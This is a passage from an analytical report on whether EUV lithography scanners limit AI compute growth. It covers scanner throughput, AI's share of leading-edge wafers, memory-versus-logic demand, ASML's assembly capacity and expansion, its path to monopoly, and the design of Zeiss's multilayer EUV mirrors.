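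Under the same assumptions, the older NXE:3600D drops from 160 wafers an hour to about 82, close to Patel's figure. ASML sold 221 low-NA scanners before 2024, and the NXE:3800E only began shipping that year, so most of the fleet at the end of 2026 is made up of NXE:3600Ds and older models. Under these assumptions, 75 wafers an hour is plausible for those machines but low for new ones.

Production records from 2022 also support a low figure for the older machines. In February, an NXE:3600D became the first EUV scanner to expose more than 3,000 wafers in a day. That record was 78% of the 3,840 a day implied by its specification. Over the whole year, 51 EUV scanners each exposed more than half a million wafers, or about 63 an hour at 90% availability. ASML had sold 128 by the start of 2022, so well over half of the fleet stayed below that level. Some of those machines were in development lines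 or still ramping up. Even so, 75 wafers an hour would have been an optimistic average for the EUV fleet in 2022. Faster new models and upgrades have since raised the average, but no public figures show by how much.

### How much the answer depends on throughput

With 2 million exposures per gigawatt and 90% availability, the result changes as follows. The last column assumes that all the scanners are used only for AI chips.

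| Wafers per hour achieved | Exposures per scanner per year | Scanners per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 100 scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 473,000 | 4.2 | 24 |
| 75 (Patel) | 591,000 | 3.4 | 30 |
| 100 | 788,000 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 125 | 986,000 | 2.0 | 49 |
| 150 | 1,183,000 | 1.7 | 59 |
| 230 (NXE:3800E specification) | 1,813,000 | 1.1 | 91 |
| 260 (NXE:3800F specification) | 2,050,000 | 1.0 | 103 |

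Using the NXE:3800E's specified speed instead of Patel's 75 wafers an hour triples the estimated output of the same scanners. For new machines, the true value is almost certainly between the two, because no fab runs a scanner at its specified speed for every available hour. At the 117 wafers an hour from the earlier example, a new NXE:3800E would make about 922,000 exposures a year, and a gigawatt would take 2.2 scanners. This is a better central guess than 3.5 for new machines, although it rests on assumed losses, and 3.5 remains reasonable for older ones.

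The other inputs matter less within their likely ranges. If availability were 80% instead of 90%, Patel's ratio would rise from 3.4 to 3.8. Five more exposures on every 3-nanometre wafer would also raise it to 3.8. Two more on every DRAM wafer would raise it further, to 4.0, because a gigawatt needs three times as many DRAM wafers as 3-nanometre wafers. A forecast based only on logic nodes could therefore miss an important part of the growth in demand for exposures.

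A forecast can also go wrong by raising throughput but not exposure counts. Patel's figures of 75 wafers an hour and 20 exposures per wafer roughly describe the current fleet and a current node. A forecast for 2030 that uses faster scanners should also use the higher exposure counts that ASML expects at 1.4 nanometres and beyond. If average throughput rises from 75 to 100 wafers an hour while each gigawatt comes to need 2.6 million exposures instead of 2 million, the ratio stays almost unchanged, at 3.3 scanners per gigawatt.

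### Why 30% more scanners can add 45% more capacity

On the July call, Dassen warned analysts against looking only at the number of machines. ASML plans to ship about 30% more low-NA scanners in 2027 than in 2026, but he said the 2027 scanners would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 ones because they will be faster on average.

In 2026 ASML is still shipping the older NXE:3600D alongside the NXE:3800E, with many of the 3600Ds delivered in the first half of the year. The 3600D needs its own optics from Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's mirrors. According to Benzinga, ASML expects to use up these optics in 2026, although one or two machines might slip into 2027. After that, nearly all new low-NA scanners will be NXE:3800Es, with some NXE:3800Fs.

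The two percentages imply that the average new scanner will be about 11.5% faster in 2027 than in 2026 (1.45 ÷ 1.30 = 1.115). If a tenth of the 2027 machines are NXE:3800Fs and the rest are NXE:3800Es, their average specification will be 233 wafers an hour. The 2026 average would then be about 209, which implies that roughly 20 of the 65 scanners shipped that year are NXE:3600Ds. There would be somewhat fewer NXE:3600Ds if some of the NXE:3800Es shipped with the earlier specification of 220. ASML has not published the split.

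The 45% growth applies only to the capacity that ASML adds each year, so the fleet's total capacity grows more slowly. Suppose the 372 low-NA scanners sold by the end of 2026 have an average specified throughput of 170 wafers an hour. Adding 85 scanners with an average of 233 would increase the fleet's specified throughput by 31% and the number of scanners by 23%. The 31% is close to ASML's planned 30% increase in shipments only by coincidence.

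This source of growth will not repeat every year, because the 2027 gain comes mainly from dropping a model that is 30% slower than its successor. Replacing the NXE:3800E with the NXE:3800F will raise the throughput specification by only 13%. If ASML ships 30% more scanners in 2028, all of them NXE:3800Fs, added capacity will again grow by about 45% (1.30 × 260 ÷ 233). With an even split between the two models, it would grow by 37%.

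### Upgrades to installed scanners

Chipmakers can also upgrade the scanners they already own to increase throughput. ASML told analysts in July that it offers upgrades for every version of its low-NA EUV and immersion scanners, and plans new upgrades for 2027 and 2028 because customers have asked for them sooner. Upgrades suit chipmakers that have run out of cleanroom space, and they can take effect long before a newly ordered scanner arrives.

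Upgrading 100 NXE:3800Es from 220 to 230 wafers an hour adds 1,000 wafers an hour, about as much as four new machines. Upgrading 100 of them from the launch specification of 195 to 230 adds about as much capacity as 15 new machines. A 5% throughput improvement across 372 scanners rated at an average of 170 wafers an hour would equal about 14 new NXE:3800Es, or about a sixth of ASML's planned low-NA output for 2027.

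New scanners and upgrades mostly go to different production lines. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said on the July call that new machines are going to 2-nanometre and later 1.4-nanometre production, while many upgrades are for earlier nodes. Rubin uses 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers, so upgrades could raise the output of current AI chips.

The total effect of upgrades is hard to measure because ASML does not report how many scanners it has upgraded or by how much. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* attributes part of that year's 26.2% rise in service and field-option sales to more upgrades of EUV scanners. In July, ASML expected these sales to grow by over 30% in 2026, and by October it expected about 50%. Dassen said upgrades were the main reason third-quarter service and field-option sales exceeded ASML's forecast by €400 million. But these sales also include routine service and upgrades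 to immersion scanners, so a 50% rise in revenue could correspond to a much smaller increase in exposures.

An upgrade may also add less output in a fab than its specifications suggest. A stronger light source shortens exposure but not loading and alignment, and a faster scanner stands idle more often if the machines before or after it cannot keep up.

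## How much of the scanner fleet makes AI chips

The EUV fleet also prints phone and PC processors, ordinary memory and many other chips. As long as AI chips take a rising share of the wafers, AI compute can grow faster than total wafer capacity. The two growth factors multiply:

growth factor of AI wafers = growth factor of total wafers × growth factor of AI's share

Suppose leading-edge wafer capacity grows by 25% a year and AI's share of it rises from 12% to 50% in four years. The share then grows by about 43% a year, so the number of AI wafers grows by about 79% a year (1.25 × 1.43). The table starts from 100 wafers and holds the share at 50% after year 4.

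| Year | Total wafers | AI's share | AI wafers | Growth in AI wafers | Other wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12% | 12 | – | 88 |
| 1 | 125 | 17% | 21 | 79% | 104 |
| 2 | 156 | 24% | 38 | 79% | 118 |
| 3 | 195 | 35% | 68 | 79% | 127 |
| 4 | 244 | 50% | 122 | 79% | 122 |
| 5 | 305 | 50% | 153 | 25% | 153 |

Other buyers still get more wafers in year 4 than they had at the start, because AI chips mostly use new capacity. Once AI's share of wafers stops rising, growth in AI wafers drops from 79% to 25% within a year. This slowdown could not be delayed for long, because if AI's share kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 71% in year 5 and pass 100% in year 6.

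### AI's share in 2025

The 12% is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 and covers the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the footprint of AI video, cites it alongside a figure of about 90% for packaging and HBM.

Epoch estimated how many AI chips the four companies had made, used die sizes and yields to convert that number into wafers, and divided the result by a world supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at the 3- to 5-nanometre nodes. Twelve per cent of that supply is about 400,000 wafers. For packaging, Epoch counted TSMC's CoWoS process, which mounts logic dies and HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon.

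Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives slightly different figures, putting the four designers' share of logic at about 11% in both 2024 and 2025. Their share of CoWoS capacity fell to 80–85% as TSMC added more, and they bought nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025.

AI's share of logic therefore hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, and its wafer use grew because total output did. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* add up to about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of 53%. The low-NA fleet grew by only 17% in 2025, so much of the increase probably came from production lines that had been underused. Some of the increase may not be real, because Epoch divides TSMC's revenue by a fixed wafer price and would count a price rise as extra wafers. Either way, AI had taken almost no wafers from other buyers by the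 end of 2025.

### 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 2027

That changed in 2026, when Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips towards TSMC's 3-nanometre node. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI takes just under 60% of the node's output in 2026 and forecasts 86% for 2027.

| Input | Period | AI's share | What the estimate counts |
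|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nm | 2025 | 11–12% | AI chips of four designers |
| CoWoS packaging | 2025 | over 90%; 80–85% late in the year | AI chips of four designers |
| HBM | 2025 | over 90%; nearly all in the second half | AI chips of four designers |
| TSMC 3 nm wafers | 2026 | just under 60% | AI chips, host processors and networking |
| TSMC 3 nm wafers | 2027 (forecast) | 86% | AI chips, host processors and networking |

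The SemiAnalysis estimates cover a single node and include the processors and network chips in AI servers, which Epoch leaves out, so AI's share did not jump from 12% to 60% in a year. Calculating a figure more comparable to Epoch's requires the number of wafers. TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). According to Taiwanese press accounts cited in 정's *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (2026), TSMC has shared plans with suppliers to raise that capacity from 120,000–130,000 at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027.

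These figures imply about 1.85 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, of which AI would take 1.1 million. If AI also uses 400,000 wafers at 5 nanometres, about as many as in 2025, and total 5-nanometre output stays at 2.4 million, AI's share of the two nodes combined is about 35%. Host processors and network chips account for some of the increase from 12%, but AI's share has clearly risen steeply. This largely explains why Patel said in March 2026 that capacity no longer shifts easily from phones and PCs to AI.

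In 2027 the 3-nanometre node would produce about 2.4 million wafers, and AI would use 86% of them, or 2.1 million. AI's use of the node would nearly double in a year, because capacity would grow by a factor of 1.3 and AI's share of it by a factor of 1.45. After that, taking every remaining 3-nanometre wafer would give AI a one-time increase of only 16%.

### A rough share for the whole fleet

1.1 million 3-nanometre wafers supply about 20 gigawatts of AI chips, at Patel's ratio of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. Those chips and their memory need 40 million EUV exposures, which takes about 68 scanners at 75 wafers an hour. The older 5-nanometre AI chips might occupy another 20 scanners, if each wafer takes 15 exposures and their memory needs about as many exposures as the chips do. That makes 88 scanners, or roughly a quarter of the average low-NA fleet of about 340 in 2026. The same calculation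 for 2027 gives about 150 out of 415, or 36%.

These shares could easily be wrong by a third. If the fleet averaged 100 wafers an hour, AI's share in 2026 would be 19%. If many scanners are idle or on development lines, AI's share of the exposures that fabs actually make is higher than a quarter. The wafer shares and the gigawatt ratio also come from the same firm, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one.

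Even so, AI will probably take up the rest of the 3-nanometre capacity well before it takes up the rest of the scanner fleet. The other scanners print phone chips at 2 nanometres, non-AI chips at 5 nanometres, and DRAM for every kind of device. That capacity can be used for AI only through new chip designs, converted production lines or changes in what memory makers produce.

### Memory and logic compete for scanners

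Memory makers have become slightly larger buyers of new lithography machines than logic makers. In the first quarter of 2026, memory accounted for 51% of ASML's system sales and logic for 49%, according to Wccftech. In July, ASML expected its memory revenue to grow by 75% in 2026 and its advanced logic revenue by about 25%. The ratio of memory revenue to advanced logic revenue would then be about 40% higher than in 2025 (1.75 ÷ 1.25). These revenues cover all types of machine, so they are better evidence of a shift toward memory than of how EUV scanners are split between memory and logic.

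A scanner that supports about 30,000 logic wafers a year could instead support 118,000 DRAM wafers, which need five exposures each. By Patel's figures, AI chips need logic and DRAM exposures in a ratio of about 60 to 40. If chipmakers used all of a year's new scanners for AI chips but divided them evenly between logic and DRAM, logic would run short, and output would be about a sixth lower than with the 60–40 split.

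The best split between logic and memory is moving towards memory. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to carry about four times as much HBM as its predecessor, Rubin. They also estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4, which arrives in 2026.

This ratio limits what AI can gain from weak phone and PC sales. By their estimate, a 25% cut in consumer shipments would free 7% of DRAM output, equal in bits to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But the same wafers would yield only a third as many bits of HBM, so HBM supply would rise by about 27% of demand, or about 20% at the HBM4 ratio. Their base case is a drop of only 10% to 15%, which they think memory makers have already planned for.

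Their figures also imply that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM demand in bits. HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit, so it would take up roughly 23% of DRAM wafers. AI's share of memory wafers is higher, because AI servers also use large amounts of ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's next server processor, Vera, comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor.

### What limits reallocation

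Price does little to stop AI chip designers from getting more logic wafers. Logic dies made up only 13% to 14% of what the four designers spent on AI chip components in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 15% rise in 3-nanometre prices that TechNode reports for the second half of 2026 would add about 2% to an AI chip's component cost. Phone makers sell a much cheaper product and cannot absorb such increases as easily. Epoch concluded that AI companies could get more logic wafers in 2024 and 2025 by outbidding other customers, but had to wait for new capacity to get more packaging and HBM.

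High prices for ordinary DRAM can discourage memory makers from producing more HBM for AI. HBM used to earn them higher margins than ordinary DRAM, which gave them a reason to switch wafers to HBM. The shortage has since raised ordinary DRAM margins close to or above those of the HBM they had already sold under contract. Chiam and colleagues expect that AI companies will have to pay more in the 2027 contracts to get more HBM. Major customers have also reportedly offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix, the Korean memory maker, and to pay for its EUV scanners, according to Epoch AI.

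Contracts and long relationships slow TSMC's shift from phone chips to AI chips. Wccftech's *TSMC’s 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* cites a report by the trade paper DigiTimes that only long-standing customers were getting 3-nanometre supply. Apple is one of those customers and the largest obstacle to that shift. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity in September.

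Phone wafers are also a limited reserve for AI chips. SemiAnalysis counts 437,000 3-nanometre wafers for smartphones in 2026. Moving a quarter of them to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin processors, or two gigawatts by Patel's ratio, if memory and packaging were available.

Process differences will matter more at later nodes. Moving a chip to another node requires redesigning it, so a phone company that leaves 3 nanometres frees wafers for AI there but takes up capacity at 2 nanometres. TSMC's roadmap of April 2026 also separates processes for mobile chips from processes for AI and other high-performance chips. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider®–Apple, Nvidia, and TSMC*, calls this the first such split in the industry's roadmap since 1992. SemiAnalysis expects phones to skip A16, a 1.6-nanometre process that delivers power through the back of the chip, and return at the 1.4-nanometre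 node, which TSMC is designing for both markets. If so, A16 lines will have no phone wafers to reassign to AI. TSMC will instead decide much of how capacity is divided between phones and AI when it chooses which lines to build.

Packaging looks less restrictive than it did in 2025. Epoch puts CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026, and it could reach 260,000 by the end of 2028, according to reports. Nvidia and others can also use outside packaging companies, and Intel offers an alternative process. CoWoS was still in short supply in September, but TSMC has little reason to build more CoWoS capacity than its logic wafers can fill.

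### How to tell that the slack is running out

Comparing the growth of AI wafers with the growth of all leading-edge wafers helps show whether AI can still take capacity from other chips. While it can, AI wafers grow much faster than the total. Once there is no more capacity to take, the two rates converge, as they do in year 5 of the example. This is a better test than AI's share of a single node, since a node can fill up while AI still has room to expand elsewhere. TSMC publishes its revenue by node every quarter, which gives a rough count of total wafers, but outsiders still have to estimate the AI part. Estimates based on chip sales also lag production. Epoch assumes that about ten weeks pass between finishing a logic wafer and selling the chip.

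Phone makers' behaviour gives an earlier signal. In July, *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) reported that they were moving their best processors to 2 nanometres partly to escape the crowded 3-nanometre node. By September they faced a shortage at 2 nanometres too. *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* (Liu, 2026) forecasts that this shortage will keep them dividing their products between nodes through 2027. If they start moving new models back to older nodes or cutting volumes, AI will be taking wafers they already use as well as most of the new ones. Once little remains to take from phones and PCs, AI companies can gain wafers only from each other or from new capacity.

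Demand for scanners is a noisier signal. If chipmakers could serve AI by turning other customers away, they would need fewer new machines. But Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that chipmakers keep raising their forecasts of how many they will need. That is consistent with a market that has little slack left, but buyers also tend to ask for more than they need during a shortage.

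## How ASML assembles a scanner, and why it is the only supplier

A chipmaker that orders an EUV scanner waits more than a year for delivery, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, and then needs several more months to get it running. ASML spends less than half of that first year building the machine. In July 2026 ASML's finance chief, Dassen, said the cycle time, from the start of production in ASML's cleanrooms to shipment, had been about 22 weeks a few quarters earlier and that the company was working to cut it to 15 or 16. The rest of the lead time is spent making parts and waiting for a place in the production schedule.

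### From modules to a working scanner

A scanner consists of modules, large sub-assemblies that separate teams build and test in parallel. ASML's plant in Wilton, Connecticut, makes the upper part of the machine, which holds and moves the mask, and its San Diego plant makes parts of the light source. Outside companies supply other modules, including the mirrors from Zeiss. ASML assembles the scanner in Veldhoven, the Dutch town where the company is based.

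ASML's technicians build each scanner in a cabin, a section of cleanroom set aside for one machine. They connect the modules, pump out the air, start the light source and expose test wafers. Some faults, such as a vibration that passes from one module to another, appear only at this stage. After testing, the technicians take the scanner apart again, because a machine of about 180 tonnes with more than 100,000 parts is too big to ship in one piece. A low-NA scanner fills roughly 40 freight containers, which take 20 trucks and three cargo jets to move.

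Shipping a scanner takes days, but reassembling it takes months. ASML shipped the first parts of Intel's first High-NA scanner in December 2023, and Intel finished assembling it in April 2024, though it still had to be calibrated. A low-NA scanner should take less time to install, since ASML's crews have installed about 300 of them. The chipmaker then qualifies the machine by printing its own patterns and adjusting the settings until the wafers match those from its other scanners.

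| Step | Place | Approximate time | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making parts and waiting for a production slot | Suppliers and module plants | 30 weeks or more | Parts |
| Assembly, testing and disassembly | Mostly Veldhoven | 22 weeks, with a target of 15–16 | Cleanroom space and skilled staff |
| Transport | Road and air | Days | – |
| Reassembly | Customer's fab | 2 to 4 months | Installation crews and a finished fab |
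| Qualification | Customer's fab | Weeks to months | The chipmaker's process engineers |

The times after shipment are rough estimates, since ASML and its customers rarely publish them. Together the steps take about a year and a half, so a scanner ordered in early 2027 will probably expose few production wafers before the second half of 2028.

The constraints also affect each other. A half-built scanner occupies its cabin while it waits for a late module, so a shortage of parts also leaves less space to build other scanners. Skilled staff are scarce both at the factory in Veldhoven and at customers' sites, and a crew installing a scanner in Taiwan can't test another in Veldhoven at the same time.

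In ASML's July 2026 results interview, Fouquet, the chief executive, said the company was enlarging its teams to support higher output. ASML had announced 1,700 job cuts in January (Gore-Langton, *ASML begins building new 20,000-workplace Eindhoven campus*, 2026), but those came from a reorganisation of its technology and IT departments.

### More scanners from the same cleanrooms

ASML's plans for up to 110 low-NA scanners a year rely on its existing cleanrooms. "We have the space," Fouquet said on the July call transcribed by Benzinga, and the open question was how fast ASML could carry out the plan. A simple relation between output and cycle time makes it possible to check this claim:

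scanners in progress = scanners per year × cycle time in weeks ÷ 52

Each scanner in progress occupies about one cabin, so a shorter cycle lets the same cabins produce more scanners. Cutting the cycle from 22 weeks to 15.5, a 30% reduction, raises the possible output by 42% (22 ÷ 15.5).

| Low-NA scanners per year | In progress at 22 weeks | In progress at 15.5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 44 (sold in 2025) | 19 | 13 |
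| 65 (expected in 2026) | 28 | 19 |
| 85 (planned for 2027) | 36 | 25 |
| 90 (the 2022 plan) | 38 | 27 |
| 110 (under study for 2028) | 47 | 33 |

At the shorter cycle time, the 85 scanners planned for 2027 would need fewer places than 65 scanners need at the old one. An output of 110 scanners would need about 33 places, five more than the 28 in the second row. ASML's average cycle time for 2026 is probably already below 22 weeks, so it may be using fewer than 28 places now. At 19 weeks, for example, it would be using 24 and would need nine more by 2028.

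Some of these will come from research and development. TNW reports that ASML is reorganising its cabins to use all the space for production. This could slow work on later models, because engineers also need complete machines to test new designs. Others will probably come from the unused part of the 2022 expansion. If ASML had prepared enough space to build 90 scanners a year at 22 weeks each, it would have about 38 places, more than it needs to build 110 a year at 15.5 weeks each.

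Those 38 places could in principle produce about 128 scanners a year. This is a rough estimate of what the existing buildings allow, because ASML publishes neither the number of cabins nor the cycle time it assumed in 2022. Immersion and High-NA scanners also need cleanroom space, and Fouquet said ASML was rearranging it across all its products. The estimate also depends on ASML reaching its target cycle time. If the cycle fell only to 18 weeks, the 38 places could produce just 110 scanners a year.

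Much of the time saved is supposed to come from less testing. Dassen said ASML saw ways to "reduce the testing protocol and still maintain quality", and that customers were open to this. But a fault that testing in Veldhoven would have caught could instead appear in the customer's fab, where it would delay production and tie up an installation crew. ASML took a similar risk in 2021 and 2022, when it moved part of the final testing to customers' sites. It now has far more experience with its low-NA machines, so dropping some tests should be safer than it would have been then.

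A shorter cycle also raises output temporarily. If ASML starts 65 scanners a year and cuts the cycle by 6.5 weeks, scanners already in the cleanroom are finished earlier, and about eight extra ship during the changeover (65 × 6.5 ÷ 52). Output then returns to 65 a year unless ASML starts more machines. A jump in shipments during 2026 or 2027 could therefore overstate the rate ASML can sustain.

Even with faster assembly, each scanner needs the same number of mirrors and lasers, so making 30% more scanners takes about 30% more of each. Dassen told analysts that ASML was preparing for 110 scanners before it had orders for all of them, and TNW reports that the company was working with suppliers to remove bottlenecks.

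### The second Eindhoven campus

New buildings will not increase ASML's scanner output before 2029. On 8 September 2026, ASML began building its second large industrial campus, BIC North, and expects to complete the first phase in 2029 (ASML, 2026). The site covers about 35 hectares near Eindhoven Airport, about 7 kilometres from Veldhoven, and the first phase will include cleanroom space (Sterling, *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion*).

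This date has moved in both directions. Tom's Hardware's *ASML accelerates 50-football-fields-size mega expansion plans in the Netherlands* reported that it had moved up from 2030 to 2028. *ASML’s BIC expansion gets the final green light* (Roos, 2026) reported that in March 2026, when the city council approved the zoning plan and the province granted a nitrogen permit, ASML still wanted the first 5,000 employees there by early 2028. Six months later, ASML said it expected at least 3,000 employees there in 2029. The date slipped by about a year before construction began, and it could slip again.

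Even if the campus opens on schedule, it will have little effect on chip output before 2030. If the first phase opened in mid-2029 and immediately began building complete scanners, the first scanner would ship in the autumn and enter chip production in early 2030. Most of the 3,000 workplaces are for teams that will move from other ASML sites, so the first phase will mainly add space rather than staff. ASML could use the space they leave in Veldhoven for production, although converting offices into cleanrooms would take time.

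ASML also plans to build scanners there in a new layout it calls a "flow factory". It compares this to car and aircraft production, where work moves through the plant in a steady sequence. It aims to build and install modules faster and in larger numbers. ASML has not said how many scanners the campus will produce, or how many will be EUV machines. The site could eventually cover 350,000 square metres and hold 20,000 workplaces, but the later phases depend on demand.

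Floor space was also a political problem. In 2024 ASML threatened to expand abroad unless Dutch authorities dealt with building permits, roads and electrical connections. Gore-Langton reports that the government then pledged €2.5 billion for housing, roads, education and the power grid in the region. Construction started about two years after that pledge, so if ASML decided to build another campus on a new site, it might well not produce its first scanner there until the early 2030s.

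### How ASML became the only maker

EUV lithography began outside ASML, with researchers in Japan and the United States who projected the first patterns with this kind of light in the 1980s. In 1997 Intel and several other chipmakers formed EUV LLC, which spent about $250 million on research at three US national laboratories. The US government opposed giving access to the research to Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that then led the lithography market. It accepted ASML in 1999 after the company promised to do research and buy parts in the United States. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, an American toolmaker that also had rights to the technology, and got the Wilton plant with it.

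Nikon and Canon continued to work on EUV in Japanese research programmes. Nikon built a test machine that could expose a full-size chip pattern, and Canon built a smaller research tool, but by the early 2010s both had stopped pursuing a commercial scanner. They had been losing the immersion market to ASML, which left them less money for a project with no clear end date. The light source was still far too weak for volume production, and the 2008 financial crisis had cut sales of all chipmaking equipment.

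ASML faced the same technical problems but shared the cost with its three largest customers. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to put €1.38 billion into its research over five years, including work on EUV and on larger wafers. They also bought 23% of its shares for €3.85 billion, which ASML passed on to its other shareholders rather than spending on research. The shares still gave the three customers a stake in ASML's success, at a time when any of them could have backed a competitor.

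ASML also secured its main suppliers. In 2013 it bought Cymer, the San Diego company that was developing the light source, for about €2 billion. Zeiss, ASML's long-time partner, makes the mirrors and supplies them to no other maker of EUV scanners. A competitor would therefore need its own light source and mirrors as well as the rest of the scanner. These ties protect ASML from competition, but they also mean its output can grow only as fast as a few specialised companies can expand.

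Reuters' *Exclusive-ASML plots future of chipmaking tools for AI beyond EUV* (2026) reports that ASML spent more than a decade and billions of dollars developing EUV. ASML puts its research spending at more than €6 billion over 17 years. Spread over the 313 EUV scanners it had sold by the end of 2025, that is about €19 million each, less than a tenth of the price of a new one. At today's prices, the cost of development alone would therefore not keep a large company out of the market.

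A new supplier would find time and experience harder to buy. ASML delivered its first two full-field test machines in 2006 and its first volume model in 2017, and much of the work in those 11 years went into making the machines run reliably. It still learns from every scanner in use, because when engineers find the cause of a breakdown in one fab, they can apply the repair to similar machines everywhere. A new supplier would start without that experience, and a chipmaker would have to risk expensive production lines to help it gain any.

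Because ASML is the only supplier, no other company can make up a shortfall in EUV scanners over the next few years. The monopoly also gives ASML reasons to expand cautiously. ASML would bear most of the cost of empty cleanrooms if demand collapsed, and customers who cannot get a scanner this year cannot buy one elsewhere.

### The promise not to become a bottleneck

In April 2026, a month after Patel argued that scanners would become the main constraint on AI compute, Fouquet told shareholders that ASML would avoid being a bottleneck "by all possible means", according to Sterling and Vifflin's *ASML Determined Not to Become Chip Industry Bottleneck* (2026). He called late delivery the biggest threat to ASML's position because it would tempt customers to look for other suppliers or technologies, as he said they had done before. This makes his stated intent credible, but he did not commit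 to a number of scanners.

ASML was a bottleneck during the Covid pandemic, when it could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the boom, according to *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026). It responded by planning to become a much larger company. Bits&Chips' *ASML’s capacity planning isn’t an exact science* reports that ASML raised its target from 70 low-NA scanners a year to 90 seven months after setting the original target.

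Van Gerven also explains how Fouquet could have been right even if AI companies ran short of chips. ASML only has to meet demand from chipmakers, which expand cautiously because they have lived through past slumps. Elon Musk complained that Samsung, TSMC and Micron would not grow faster than they found comfortable, and a Broadcom executive called TSMC's capacity a bottleneck. If TSMC orders fewer scanners than its customers would like, chips can run short even if ASML delivers every machine on time. Van Gerven notes that Musk's planned Terafab could change this by placing large orders of its own.

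In July ASML still described supply and demand as balanced. Dassen said 85 scanners in 2027 was a fair balance between customer demand and what ASML was asking of itself and its suppliers. Sterling and Vifflin's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (2026) reports that he said the expansion allowed for Terafab's needs. One analyst welcomed the plan as "easing lithography constraints". But Fouquet warned that demand for 2027 and 2028 had not settled.

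By October he expected planned supply to fall short in both years. KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* recalls the April promise, which ASML will not keep under its current plans. Chipmakers now want more scanners than ASML can deliver, so their caution no longer fully explains why capacity grows slowly. The shortage begins in 2027, a year before the earliest date in Patel's forecast.

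The October statement does not show that scanners limit AI compute more than anything else does, because additional scanners would help only if chipmakers had enough finished buildings, other equipment and staff to use them. ASML's incentives also changed between the two statements. In April it wanted to reassure customers and investors, while in October it was preparing to raise prices, which is easier during a shortage.

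The effect depends heavily on the size of the shortfall, which Fouquet did not give. If customers wanted 100 low-NA scanners in 2027 and received 85, the cumulative number sold by the end of the year would be 457 instead of 472, or about 3% lower. If they wanted 170 and received 85, so that ASML again met only half of demand, the total would be 16% lower than with full supply. The effect on the newest chips would be larger in either case, because most new scanners go to the most advanced production lines.

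## Mirrors and optics from Zeiss

To ship 85 low-NA scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028, ASML needs a complete set of mirrors for each one. Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor division of Zeiss, supplies all of the mirrors. ASML can speed up its assembly by cutting tests, but the mirrors probably take longer to make than the scanner takes to assemble.

### Why EUV scanners use mirrors

DUV scanners focus light with lenses of very pure glass, which is transparent at 193 nanometres. No material is transparent enough to make lenses for EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. An EUV photon carries about 92 electronvolts of energy, compared with 6.4 for a DUV photon, and can knock electrons out of any atom. A thousandth of a millimetre of glass absorbs practically all EUV light, and so do a few millimetres of air. EUV scanners therefore use mirrors instead of lenses and keep the light in a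 near-vacuum.

Ordinary metal mirrors don't work either, because a polished metal surface reflects well under 1% of the EUV light that strikes it head-on. EUV mirrors instead carry a stack of very thin layers, alternately molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between the two materials reflects only about 0.15% of the light, but the reflections reinforce each other if their wave crests line up. For light that arrives head-on, this happens when one pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick:

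2 × thickness of one pair ≈ wavelength

Each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick. Light that reflects from the next pair down crosses the pair above it twice, so it comes out one full wavelength behind and in step with the rest. Half of the 13.5-nanometre wavelength is 6.75 nanometres, but each pair is about 6.9 nanometres thick because the wavelength changes slightly inside the materials.

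When reflected waves are in step, their heights add up, and the energy grows with the square of the total height. A reflection with 0.15% of the incoming energy has about 4% of the incoming wave's height, so ten boundaries together reflect nearly 40% of the height and roughly 15% of the energy. The gain levels off after 40 to 50 pairs of layers because the layers also absorb light, so little reaches the deeper ones. The best mirrors reflect about 70% of the light, close to the theoretical limit of about 75% for these two materials. According to ZEISS's *More light for more details*, the mirrors for High-NA scanners have more than a hundred layers, or over 50 pairs, which is about where the gain levels off.

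The stack alternates molybdenum and silicon, under a ruthenium cap about 2 nanometres thick that protects the layers below from oxidation. Some popular accounts mistakenly describe the stack as molybdenum and ruthenium. Ruthenium would be a poor substitute for silicon because it absorbs about nine times as much EUV light. Its optical properties are also closer to molybdenum's, so each boundary between layers would reflect less.

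### How much light reaches the wafer

On its way to the wafer, the light reflects from a collector mirror in the light source, several mirrors in the illuminator, which shapes the beam, then the mask, and finally the projection optics, which shrink the image. With three mirrors in the illuminator and six in the projection optics, that makes 11 reflections. If each reflects 70%, the share that arrives is:

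0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.020, or 2%

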